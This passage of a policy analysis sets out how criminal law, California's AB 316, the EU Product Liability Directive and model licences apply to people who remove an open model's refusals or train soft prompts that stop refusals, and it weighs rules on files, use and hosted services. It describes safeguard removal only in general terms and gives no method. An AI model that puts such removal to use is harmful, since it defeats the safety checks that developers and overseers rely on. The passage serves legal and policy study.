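No rule in force forbids people from removing a model's refusals at home. If they then commit fraud or break into a computer, the usual criminal laws apply, whether the model was open or closed. Someone who alters a model and gives it to others is harder to hold responsible. Criminal law generally requires proof that they meant to help with a crime, and someone who publishes a model for anyone to download can point to its legitimate uses.

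Civil law may go further. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents people who modify an AI, as well as its developers and users, from defending themselves against a lawsuit for harm by arguing that the AI acted on its own. The law doesn't create a new duty of care, so the injured person still has to prove the rest of the case.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, then puts it on the market, takes on the maker's liability for defects. A company that removes a model's safeguards and sells it could have to compensate people the model injures. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and this exemption probably covers most volunteers who upload altered models.

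Developers can also use their licences to forbid certain changes to a model. Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) notes that the terms of open models vary widely. A developer could sue someone who broke such a term, if it could identify them, but GLM-5.2's permissive licence has no such terms.

### Could a rule target soft prompts?

Most existing rules would not cover soft prompts because the rules depend on how much computing someone uses. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. A person could train a soft prompt for French replies on a million tokens, about one six-millionth as many. The computing used would be far below the one-third threshold in the Commission's guidelines. It is also doubtful that a soft prompt modifies the model, since the weights stay the same.

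Rules on use avoid this problem. The US order's section on crime applies to anyone who uses AI to break into a computer, whether they use a soft prompt, an altered model or an ordinary request. AB 316 similarly covers anyone who used the AI, even if a court decides they did not modify it.

A government could also ban files based on their purpose. The UK government took this approach in its Crime and Policing Bill of 2025, which included an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying tools designed to create child sexual abuse images. The definition of a tool includes information in electronic form, so it could cover a small file of vectors as well as a whole model. The approach works because creating these images is never acceptable outside a few authorised uses. A soft prompt that stops refusals, however, could help a fraudster, but it could also help Hugging Face's investigators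 or a researcher testing a defence.

Such a ban would be hard to enforce because soft prompts are small and hard to read. Anyone with the model and the skill can also train a replacement, so removing a soft prompt from a website would achieve less than removing an altered model.

Hosted services are easier to regulate, because the embeddings have to pass through a company's server. A government could require commercial hosts to accept embeddings only from identified customers and to keep records of the embeddings and the replies. This would add little burden, since most customers send only text, but it would not affect people who run models at home. No case of soft prompt misuse has been reported so far, so security guidance for hosts would be a more proportionate first step than a new law.
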